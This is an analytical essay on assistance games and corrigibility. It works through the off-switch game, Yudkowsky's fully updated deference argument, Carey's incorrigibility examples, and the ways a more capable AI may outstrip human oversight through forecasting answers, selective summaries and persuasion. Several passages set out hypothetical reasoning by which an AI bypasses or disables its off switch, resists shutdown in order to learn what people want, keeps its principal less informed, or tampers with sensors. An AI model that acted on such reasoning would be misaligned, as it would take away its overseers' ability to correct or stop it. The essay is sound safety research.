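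According to Christiano, Russell accepts that the problem may be hard in general but thinks that cognitive science may keep up with AI, so that people always have a model of human error good enough for the AI systems they are using. Better psychology would help with the many errors that people recognize as errors, such as forgetting that the contracts are in the folder. The servant could also use it to learn exactly when and why the man eats cake. But it isn't clear what finding would show that eating the cake was the error and the diet was what he wanted.

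Perhaps the dieter has no settled preference to discover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by separate standards, tries to weigh those standards against each other, and then decides. The dieter, like Joe in the cafeteria, may never have weighed pleasure against health. If so, both of the sensible explanations are wrong, because each gives him a ranking he hasn't made. A servant could represent this with an incomplete ranking, which would let it distinguish a preference he hasn't formed from one it hasn't learned.

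The AI still needs a way to decide what to do when instructions leave the person's wishes unclear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have it follow the standards of a good assistant, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected. A designer could then cite the agreed standard, much as a judge can cite the customs of lawyers, without claiming to know what the person would want on reflection. Few designers work this way so far. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still describes turning preferences into data points as the dominant approach, and criticizes current methods for treating preferences as uniform and unchanging.

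### Systems built on assistance games

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. A robot that is uncertain about θ has to plan for everything the person might want and everything it might learn later, so the computation grows rapidly. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the human already knows θ to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. Their method also let them drop the assumption that the human is rational. Even so, most games before 2025 had about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid.

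In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that helps a person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either player scores 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1. With a standard learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early moves were wrong and lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, and used those predictions to search for good actions, much as the program AlphaZero searches for chess moves. In simulation, the new assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158.

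The designers had to supply the parts that an assistance game leaves open. The possible goals are arrangements of blocks, and the prior is a collection of houses from an earlier dataset. The designers compared eight simulated people as candidates for the error model. Some learned to build as efficiently as possible, some imitated five people recorded over 18 sessions, and others combined imitation with planning. The table shows four of the eight. The first score measures how badly each one predicted the actions of real people building alone, so lower is better.

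| Simulated person | Prediction error | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder, standard learning method | 12.23 | 99% |
| Efficient builder, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The efficient builders were far too good and predicted real people poorly. Pure imitation predicted single actions best, but its small mistakes accumulated and it built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues chose imitation with planning as their error model, even though it predicted slightly less well. They chose it because it worked at about the speed of real people and produced assistants that also did well with the other simulated people.

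They then tested the assistant with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. The other four, in random order, were alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, and with the expert. Participants rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0, and they needed fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and someone removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The study didn't include an assistant trained on human ratings, as most commercial chatbots are, because that method was hard to apply to the game.

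This is good evidence that an uncertain assistant can be useful on a large scale, but the dieter's problem couldn't have arisen. Participants saw the plan as a transparent outline over the game, so any block that didn't match it was clearly a mistake, whatever the player felt about it.

Laidlaw and colleagues only sketch how to extend the method to language models. Designers would collect written descriptions of tasks. One language model would play a person who wants a task done, and another would judge whether the assistant had done it. REVOIR, the method for choosing clarifying questions, already uses language models in similar roles, though it doesn't train the assistant. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that designers may have no trustworthy model of the prior, or of how a user's messages depend on what the user intends.

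The sketch suggests giving a coding assistant the goal of writing a program that passes a set of tests, only some of which the user sees. The assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user never notices. Nobody needs a theory of ideal preferences to write a hidden test that checks for crashes. But whoever writes a hidden test requiring the program to warn its users before it deletes their old files has decided what the person who asked for the program would want if they had thought of it.

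## Why an uncertain servant may stop deferring

A servant that is unsure what its manager wants has a reason to let her switch it off, because if she reaches for the switch, she has probably noticed something wrong with its plan. Russell and other supporters of assistance games hope that this reason will lead advanced AI systems to accept correction without a special rule requiring it. But the reason weakens as the servant becomes surer of what she wants or less sure of her judgement, and it may disappear if the servant can learn what she wants in some other way.

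### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this reason in a game with one decision for each player. A robot has a plan that is worth U to a human. She knows U, but the robot only has a probability for each value it might take. The robot tries to get the best result for her, and it moves first. It has three options:

- act at once and bypass her, which is worth U
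- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the plan and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead (worth U) or switches the robot off (worth 0)

Suppose the servant has a plan for clearing out the shared folder. The plan is worth 10 if it does what the manager wants and −20 if it destroys files she wants to keep. The servant thinks the plan is 60% likely to be good, so acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. If the manager never makes a mistake, waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad. If she stops one good plan in ten and approves one bad plan in ten, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6, which is still the best option.

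| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait, if she never errs | Wait, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 98% | 9.4 | 0 | 9.8 | 8.78 |

When the servant is 98% sure its plan is good, it does better to bypass a manager who sometimes errs. On average, her veto would save it 0.36 by stopping bad plans but lose it 0.98 by stopping good ones. With these values, the servant stops deferring once it is more than about 94.7% sure. When it is less than about 18% sure, it switches itself off instead of asking, because she might approve a plan that is probably bad.

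Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is perfectly rational, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information, since the robot learns from her decision whether U is positive. The argument works only because her decision depends on what she wants. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to allow it.

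They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Δ is the advantage of waiting over the next best option. π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what her interventions would lose if they were random, and it grows as the robot's best guess of U moves away from zero in either direction. If her decisions hardly depend on U, π′ is close to zero, and so is the first term.

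Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the human is not fully rational, a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch.

A designer might respond by keeping the servant less sure than its evidence justifies. If she programmed it to treat 98% as 90%, it would wait, but she would lose 0.62 on every such plan. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such losses were larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

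### What counts as a mistake by the human

The 10% in the example comes from the servant's error model, and somebody has to decide which of the manager's decisions count as errors. Sometimes this is easy. We don't need a theory of ideal preferences to see that toddlers are poor judges of driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch.

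The manager's vetoes are harder to classify. Suppose she stops the servant from deleting her former colleague's notes because she liked him, although she would probably allow it if she had a week to think. The veto is an error if the servant is supposed to follow her considered view, but not if it is supposed to follow what she wanted when she pressed the switch. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the off-switch game to the probability that the human prefers the action and the probability that she will decide rationally. The servant can't determine the second probability from the manager's behaviour until someone has specified what it would be rational for her to do.

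What the designer counts as an error can decide whether the servant obeys. Suppose the servant is 90% sure that its plan is good. If the manager errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 7.9 and acting is worth 7, so it waits. A designer who counts most hurried decisions as errors might put the rate at 25%. Waiting would then be worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.25 × (−20) = 6.25, and the servant would bypass her. The manager, her words and the folder are the same in both cases. If the designer's only defence of the higher rate is that the manager would decide differently with more time, the designer has made a hidden choice to idealize her, and she loses the power to stop the servant.

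The game also assumes that a good plan is worth the same to her whether or not the servant asks first, but many people care about having the final say. At 98%, the servant gains only 0.62 by bypassing her, so it would wait if being bypassed lowered the plan's value to her by more than that. An assistance game can include this preference, and the servant could learn it. But the servant would still bypass her if it learned that she didn't mind, and at higher stakes she would have to mind much more for it to wait. If a designer sets a large penalty for bypassing any user, whatever that user says, the servant's deference comes from that rule instead of its uncertainty.

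### Obedience under a wrong model of the person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extended the question from one decision to a long series of orders. In each round, a human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. Only the human knows the weights, so the robot estimates them from her orders and takes whichever action looks best.

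Milli and colleagues compare this robot with one that always obeys. They prove that the best possible robot does at least as well as the obedient one in every round, and that the two behave identically only if the human always gives the best order. As the robot learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her. A human who makes more mistakes can gain more from a disobedient robot in the long run, but the robot learns more slowly from her orders because they are noisier evidence.

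These results assume that the robot has the right model of the human. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features the human cared about obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

Missing features are dangerous. Suppose, for example, that the servant considers only size and age when choosing which of three files to delete. One is small and new, another is large and old, and the third is exactly halfway between them on both measures. No weighting of size and age makes the middle file the uniquely best one to delete. If the manager orders the servant to delete the middle file because it is a duplicate, the servant can't make sense of the order and will probably delete something else. Its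 uncertainty doesn't help, because none of the hypotheses it is considering includes duplicates.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect this. One of their robots chooses the weights that best explain the human's orders, without using any prior beliefs about those weights. If the designer limits how large the weights can be, this robot follows a first order whenever some set of weights would justify it. So the designer can have it obey for a trial period and check how many of the orders it would have followed if each had been its first. If it would often have refused, it is probably missing features and should go on obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this robot did better than an untested one when features were missing, and just as well when no features were missing.

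Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that the test can fail if the robot's model of the world is wrong. (CIRL is the original name for the assistance game.) Suppose a bug makes the servant treat archiving and deleting as the same operation. During the trial, it reads every order as "remove the file", so it predicts the manager's orders perfectly, passes, and then deletes everything she wanted archived.

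Carey's main example is a programming error in how the system values results. The system can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which it is and tells the system what to do. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, so that the system values the −50 outcome at +54. A system with this error always takes the risky action. The error and the bad outcome occur together 5% of the time, which lowers the human's expected score by 2.5. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected score.

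Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system sees no reason to follow it. Carey then considers several repairs:

| Repair | What happens | Best average score for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-code obedience to the shutdown command | She orders the safe action and shuts the system down if it disobeys | 0.9 |
| The same, but the system can avoid the place where the command works | The faulty system avoids it | Negative |
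| Give the system a large reward for shutting down | It shuts down even when it has no fault | 0 |
| Give it the same reward for shutting down as for continuing | It accepts shutdown if avoiding the command costs a little, but not if avoiding it gains a little | 0.9 or negative |

The theorems about deference do not apply to this system because they assume that its beliefs about what the human wants are correct given the evidence. The programmers built in uncertainty about what the human wants, but not about whether they had written the reward function correctly. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where everything else has failed, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He prefers a small module that programmers can verify separately and that the system has no reason to remove.

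Even a servant that considers the right hypotheses can become impossible to correct for a while. In a block-building example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot take turns to build one of two shapes. Two blocks are already in place and two remain. To build shape A, the human must put the next block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose she wants A, puts her block at the side, and the robot starts out with probability b that A is her goal. The robot assumes that she acts well but isn't trying to teach it anything, so someone who wanted B would put the block at the side half the time. Its belief in A rises to at most

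b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is 0.3, this is only about 0.46, and the robot finishes shape B. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of B, neither of her two moves can stop it. The analysis leaves out more unusual moves, such as putting a block far away, which might confuse the robot into doing nothing.

The robot can fix this by treating her move as a signal. Someone who wanted B could make that obvious by building upwards, so a block at the side must mean A. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that this works for a limited class of games, and argues that reading actions this way gives people more control even if they aren't deliberately teaching. A servant that read more into the manager's actions would therefore be easier to stop, but also easier to mislead by accident.

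### Deference when neither side knows everything

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters about the plan, but the manager has forgotten the contracts. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where the human and the AI each have private information.

One of their examples also involves deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The AI knows whether the code it has obtained for the job is legacy code written for 1.0 or modern code written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and the human and the AI can't exchange messages. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

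| Her computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for her decision, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average result is 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only for modern code. She still refuses on 1.0 and approves on 2.0, and the average rises to 7/4. So an AI that shares her goals exactly, and knows she reasons perfectly, should still sometimes act without asking her.

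If the AI told her which code it has, she would approve only the two good combinations, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. But an AI that can pass on only part of that information can defer less than one that can pass on nothing. This makes the content of a question even more important. If a servant asks only "May I run the clean-up?", the manager has to guess what it found in the folder.

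An AI may also defer less when the human has more information. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI asks about both kinds of code when the human knows only the first digit of the version number, but when she knows the full number, it asks about only one kind and runs the other without permission. The average score rises from 1 to 4/3, so she benefits even though the AI consults her less. If she doesn't infer anything from the AI's asking, however, telling her more may lower the score, which can give the AI an incentive to keep her less informed.

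For a very capable servant, the most important result concerns an AI that already knows everything the human knows. Garber and colleagues prove that such an AI never needs to defer, because the human has no information to add. They assume a single round, no penalty for asking questions, and a human who reasons perfectly, so the result doesn't depend on her making mistakes.

### The argument from fully updated deference

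Yudkowsky argues that a capable enough AI will expect to reach this point and act accordingly beforehand. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the manager puts a servant in charge of refitting the office on a fixed budget, and the servant is far more capable than she is. The servant thinks she is equally likely to want meeting rooms, quiet desks or a kitchen, and that she knows which. It starts on the meeting rooms, and she reaches for the switch. It concludes that she doesn't want meeting rooms, so quiet desks and a kitchen are now 50% likely each.

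Suppose that spending the whole budget on the right thing is worth 100 if the servant does it and 60 if the manager has to finish the job herself. Money spent on the wrong thing is worth nothing. The servant's first five policies are the ones Yudkowsky considers on behalf of those who hope uncertainty will make an AI accept shutdown, and the sixth is the one he raises as an objection.

| Policy | Expected value |
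|---|---|
| 1. Carry on with meeting rooms | 0 |
| 2. Switch to desks | 50 |
| 3. Switch to a kitchen | 50 |
| 4. Spend half on each | 50 |
| 5. Shut down and let her finish | 60 |
| 6. Avoid shutdown, find out what she wants, then build it | 95, if finding out costs 5 |

With only the first five policies available, the servant shuts down, even though it is much better at the work than she is. A wider range of possible wants would make this result stronger, because the servant's guesses would be worth less. The sixth policy reverses it. The argument has roughly these steps:

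1. The servant accepts shutdown only if it expects her to get a better result without it than it could get by any other policy.
2. It expects this only because her choices reflect something about her wants that it doesn't know.
3. If her choices reflect her wants, the servant can learn those wants by watching her and asking her.
4. Once it has learned them, it can satisfy them better than she can.
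5. It therefore does better to avoid shutdown, learn and then act.
6. It can foresee all this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

The servant can stop deferring while it is still uncertain. In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Yudkowsky says that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects further evidence to resolve its remaining doubts. This is the same rule that determines when to stop asking clarifying questions, applied to everything the servant could learn. The servant then acts on the average of its remaining hypotheses.

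A designer might try to block the third step by making the servant believe it can't discover what the manager wants. Yudkowsky argues that this undermines the reasons for deferring. If her behaviour has nothing to do with her wants, the servant has no reason to expect a better result from leaving the job to her. Her behaviour might instead be uninformative because she would do something fairly good whichever hypothesis about her wants is true, such as buying furniture that suits both a kitchen and a quiet room. But a more capable servant could probably find an even better compromise.

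Russell replied that the sixth policy is itself a plan, and the manager might object to it. If the servant would block a corridor or use up the budget by staying on to observe, it should propose this and let her decide. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem. This is a good reply as long as the manager makes no mistakes, because waiting for her decision is then never worse than bypassing her.

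The servant has less reason to defer when the manager makes mistakes. In the example with a 60% chance that the plan is good, waiting for a manager who errs 10% of the time is worth 4.6. If the servant could instead disable the switch, learn for certain whether the plan is good, and then decide, the result would be worth 6 minus the value lost in learning. The servant would bypass her whenever that loss was less than 1.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds only if the human's decision is the robot's sole source of information about what she wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats this as a separate condition for deference, in addition to a well-calibrated robot and a reasonably rational human.

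Instead of finishing the job alone, the manager could also shut the servant down, repair it and start it again. If the repaired version would produce a result worth 97, shutting down is better than the sixth policy. But the servant will accept the shutdown only if it believes the repair will be an improvement. If the manager really wants a nursery and the servant has never considered that, it will expect the repaired version to waste the budget.

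### Whether the fault lies in the prior

Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to shut it down and point out that it doesn't yet know the colour. It asks them, learns that the colour is red, and no longer needs them. Russell objects that an AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given zero probability to everything else people might want. On this view, the designers should fix the prior, and deference is not the problem.

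Some defenders of assistance games develop this into a dilemma. If the servant's prior includes what the manager really wants, a capable servant will eventually work it out, and it will be right when it then concludes that shutting down would be bad for her. If the prior leaves out what she wants, the servant may go badly wrong, but a design mistake would be a problem for almost any approach. A more capable servant will also hold fewer mistaken beliefs about the world, so the danger should shrink as it improves.

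The last claim is true of ordinary facts, such as how much a kitchen costs. But the servant's rules for inferring wants determine what it counts as a mistake about wants, and greater intelligence won't correct those rules. Giving some probability to every possible want isn't enough, even if the servant could do the calculations. The servant considers the right explanation of the dieter's behavior from the start, but watching him never makes it any surer of that explanation. It eventually learns to expect him to ask for cake on 30% of Fridays, and after that his requests teach it nothing. It would stop deferring to him without ever finding out what he wants.

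At that point, the escape argument no longer applies to the servant, because the servant isn't waiting for his answers. Any idealization in the designer's prior or error model then determines what happens to him, and he can't overrule it.

Christiano accepts much of the diagnosis but thinks Yudkowsky's main point still holds. Many researchers doubt that anyone can write a procedure that would learn people's values correctly from unlimited data. They are interested in AI systems that accept correction because this might remove the need for such a procedure. Christiano considers fully updated deference a good argument that, in the limit, uncertainty doesn't remove that need. He adds that someone could still be optimistic about uncertainty if the limit is far away. He is less excited about this himself, because he thinks an AI is very unlikely to kill everyone because it is unsure whether people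 would mind.

Christiano finds Russell's hope that cognitive science will keep up with AI mostly plausible if the approach is used briefly as a stopgap, or if AI automates much of cognitive science. A stopgap might let people use more capable systems safely while they look for something better. But people would need to know when the servant has outgrown their model, and by then the servant may no longer let them replace it.

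### Whether a servant that has learned correctly should keep deferring

If a servant has learned what the manager wants, it is hard to say why it should let her make a mistake. Yudkowsky uses the word "Sovereign" for an AI that reliably does what people want and that nobody would ever need to stop. He agrees that a perfect rule for learning human preferences would produce one. But that AI would still refuse to be shut down, and if its programmers had left out a single line of the rule, they could not add it later. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should in the long term decide for themselves when to obey. A self-driving car should hand over control to its owner when she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual driving by accident. Milli and colleagues want robots to err on the side of obedience until their models are good enough.

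A servant that has learned something false can be as confident as one that has learned correctly. Suppose the manager is choosing between two designs, and any servant she gets will be 98% sure of its plan. That confidence is justified in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a fault like the one Carey describes makes all the servant's plans bad. If servants act whenever this seems best to them, the average result is 0.9 × 9.4 + 0.1 × (−20) = 6.46. If they always wait for her, and she errs 10% of the time, the average is 0.9 × 8.78 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7.70. She should choose the design that waits, even though every servant she might get would calculate that acting is better. If the other numbers stay the same, waiting is better whenever more than about 3.3% of servants are faulty.

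A servant that knew this could lower its own confidence. If it learns that one servant in ten is faulty and allows for that, it is only about 88% sure of its plan, so it waits. But this works only if the fault has not also affected how the servant allows for faults, and only until evidence convinces the servant that it is sound. Yudkowsky suggests that a lasting solution would need an AI to believe that its conclusions about what people want will be wrong however it reasons, even after it takes this belief into account. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which Death correctly predicts which of two cities a man will choose and waits for him there. Nobody has shown how to build an AI that reasons this way about its own values.

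Other designs don't depend on uncertainty about what people want. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), one ranks its objectives in strict order and provably meets the usual criteria for accepting correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on Garber and colleagues' game and adds a penalty for any first move that permanently removes future options. Such a penalty can apply equally to a servant that is 98% sure of its plan and to one that is 60% sure.

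## When the servant is far more capable than the person it asks

A servant that defers only because it is uncertain may stop deferring once it expects to learn nothing more. A designer might require it to keep asking, but this protects the person it asks only as long as her answers decide what happens. A far more capable servant can predict most of her answers, and its copies can raise more questions than she has time to hear. Its plans may be too complicated for her to follow, and it may be very good at changing her mind.

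### Forecast answers in place of real ones

In the example of the former colleague's notes, the right action is worth 10 points and a wrong deletion −30, a difference of 40. A servant that is 80% sure the manager wants the notes deleted gains 0.2 × 40 = 8 points from her answer. A more capable servant that has read her messages for years might be 99.9% sure. Her answer is then worth only 0.001 × 40 = 0.04 points, while asking still loses 5. If the servant asks only to get information, it will act on its forecast of her answer without asking.

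By its own figures, the servant is right to delete without asking. Over 10,000 such decisions, it would expect to make ten wrong deletions and lose 400 points, while asking every time would lose 50,000. The manager might well agree to this policy if the 99.9% figure were accurate. But once the servant stops asking, it has no new answers to compare with its forecasts. If her priorities changed and its accuracy fell to 80%, it would learn of this only if she discovered a wrong deletion and complained.

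She could check the servant by answering a random sample of the questions whose answers it thinks it can predict. To be 95% confident that it is right at least 99.9% of the time, she would need about 3,000 answers that all matched its forecasts. At a minute each, that would take her 50 hours, and the sample might not include any case as unusual as the forgotten contracts.

Some researchers have proposed forecasting people's judgments on purpose. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a path from systems that only provide information to systems that act. The system would simulate whether a person would have endorsed an action, and take it automatically if it was confident enough that they would have. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes asking people many questions about what they want and training a model of their values on the answers.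 It defines those values as whatever makes people choose as they do, "suitably corrected by reflection", so the model would include some idealization from the start.

Christiano described a servant that mostly predicts a person's answers instead of asking. He claimed that it would fail catastrophically only if it predicted badly or if a servant that really asked would have failed too. Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepts this, but expects that most servants worth building could not predict people reliably at the most critical moments. He imagines ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth holds white balls. Given the earlier answers, the AI reasonably predicts "red" again, but anyone who looked inside would see that this is wrong. Similarly, the manager may have approved deleting nine former colleagues'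 notes because she hardly knew them, and the AI may not know that the tenth colleague was a friend.

Small errors can also add up. Yudkowsky considers an important objection that a person would raise in about one round of instructions in a hundred. In any single round she probably won't raise it, so a servant that always acts on its best guess of what she would say never takes the objection into account. If a real manager had an independent 1% chance of raising it in each round, the probability that she would raise it at least once would be 63% over 100 rounds and 99% over 500. The servant could imitate this by randomly sampling what she might say, so that the objection came up as often as she would raise it.

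Yudkowsky also mentions that people may answer a question differently if they never experienced the earlier ones, and random forecasts don't solve this problem. After the servant has forecast a hundred of her answers, the manager knows almost nothing about the project she has supposedly been directing. The servant could predict how she would answer the next question now, or how she would answer it if she had followed the project throughout. The two forecasts may differ, and she hasn't chosen between them. A designer who prefers the second because a manager who had followed the project would understand the question has made a hidden choice to idealize her.

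### More questions than a person can answer

Suppose a company runs 30,000 copies of the servant, and each copy asks one question an hour that takes a minute to answer. People would then have to spend 500 hours answering questions for every hour the copies run. If the copies work day and night, the company needs 2,100 people on 40-hour weeks to answer them. Something like this already happens on a smaller scale. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers used coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

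If a single manager can answer 60 questions an hour, only one in 500 will reach her. The company could rank the questions by the value of an answer and send her the top 60. To do this, it must estimate the loss from each possible mistake, which can mean choosing whether to count her annoyance this afternoon or her regret in three months. With one servant, that choice determined whether it asked about the notes, but with 30,000 copies it determines which parts of the company's work she hears about.

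The ranking also misses losses that are small but frequent. Suppose the top 60 questions are worth 10 points each, and another 5,000, all about former colleagues' notes, are worth 4 each. She answers the first group, worth 600 points in total, but never sees the second, worth 20,000. The copies could combine those 5,000 questions into one about how to handle such notes. This would save her a lot of time, but someone would have to decide which cases are similar enough to combine, and her answer would also apply to her friend's notes.

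Reading every proposal before it goes ahead takes even more time than answering selected questions, and Yudkowsky warned that people may stop reading carefully if they rarely find anything wrong. If a servant gets 10% of its plans wrong and its user catches nine mistakes in ten, 1% of its plans go ahead with a mistake. If the servant improves until it gets only 1% wrong but the user stops checking, the figure is still 1%. The user saves time but is no safer, and if the better servant also takes on bigger jobs, each bad plan does more damage.

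The evidence from practice is more mixed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study by Anthropic, found that experienced users of its programming agent Claude Code let it act without individual approval more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. This is sensible if a mistake becomes visible in time to stop it, but deleting a forgotten contract takes less than a second and looks like any other deletion.

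### Summaries of plans the principal can't follow

Suppose the servant proposes to reorganize the company's records by making 40,000 changes to its storage, backups and access rules. The manager could read the list for a month without understanding the changes' combined effect, so the servant writes her a one-page summary. The servant could accurately write that the plan would halve storage costs and keep every file. It could also accurately write that the company would depend on a single supplier's software to open anything more than ten years old. She might approve the plan after reading the first statement and refuse it after reading the second. She could check the servant's earlier question about the notes by opening the folder, but here she has almost nothing to go on except the summary.

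One summary may have to cover many hours of work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a finding by METR, an organization that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks at least 16 hours long, measured by the time a skilled person would need. A manager who spends five minutes on a summary of such a task spends about half a percent of the time a person would have needed to do it.

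She can judge some plans by their results without understanding how they work. If storage costs fall by half, she will see it in the accounts. But results can mislead. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that uses it to find actions whose predicted readings look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, and others lead to futures that look fine on camera but are catastrophically bad. The model may contain the information that something is wrong, but getting it to report this is an open problem.

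Solving that problem would make the servant honest, but the servant would still have to decide what to put on the page. It can't report all 40,000 changes, and leaving out the unimportant ones requires judging what is important to her. A designer could fix the headings in advance and require the servant to list what it can't undo, who would lose access to something, and what it is least sure about. The dependence on one supplier might not fit under any of these headings. She could also have a second servant write the strongest case against the plan, which would help as long as the second servant doesn't overlook the same things as the first.

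### Persuasion by a capable servant

A servant that can talk to the manager has more ways to affect her answer than the wording of a single question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much conversation with AI changes people's minds, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. Persuaders who were random members of the public could win £10, and the other human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

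| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same kind of debaters after coaching | Two further 4-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
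| AI systems | A prompt telling them to persuade by providing information | About 13 |

In the first two experiments, no individual human persuader did reliably better than the AI. In the fourth, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

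The advantage seems to come from how much the AI writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims was a better predictor of persuasion than the number of accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

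The AI systems in these experiments had instructions to persuade, and a servant that asks a question need not have such instructions. But they persuaded people mainly by giving them information, which a good servant also does before it asks. A servant that tells the manager everything relevant about the records plan, quickly and at length, is doing what moved people most in these experiments, even if it has no preference about her answer. A designer can make the servant's messages less persuasive by limiting their length and speed, which worked here. But shorter messages hold fewer facts, so the servant's choice of facts matters more.

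When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect after four and a half months. This fading is reassuring about people's long-term opinions but less so about single decisions, because the manager needs to agree only once for the servant to delete the notes. The experiments also used paid volunteers talking to strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI might not outdo people whom the listener already knows and trusts, but after years of good work, the manager might also trust the servant.

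A question can also do harm before the person answers it. Yudkowsky gives the deliberately strange example of an AI that works out that a much wiser version of its user would want to stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes, because doing so might change the user's mind. The AI asks whether the user would like to check. An AI that searches for whatever would change a person's mind may find things that change it without giving the person reasons. In an everyday case, a servant asks the manager whether she wants to keep notes in which her former colleague insulted her. She can't decide without learning about the insults, and she might have preferred not to know.

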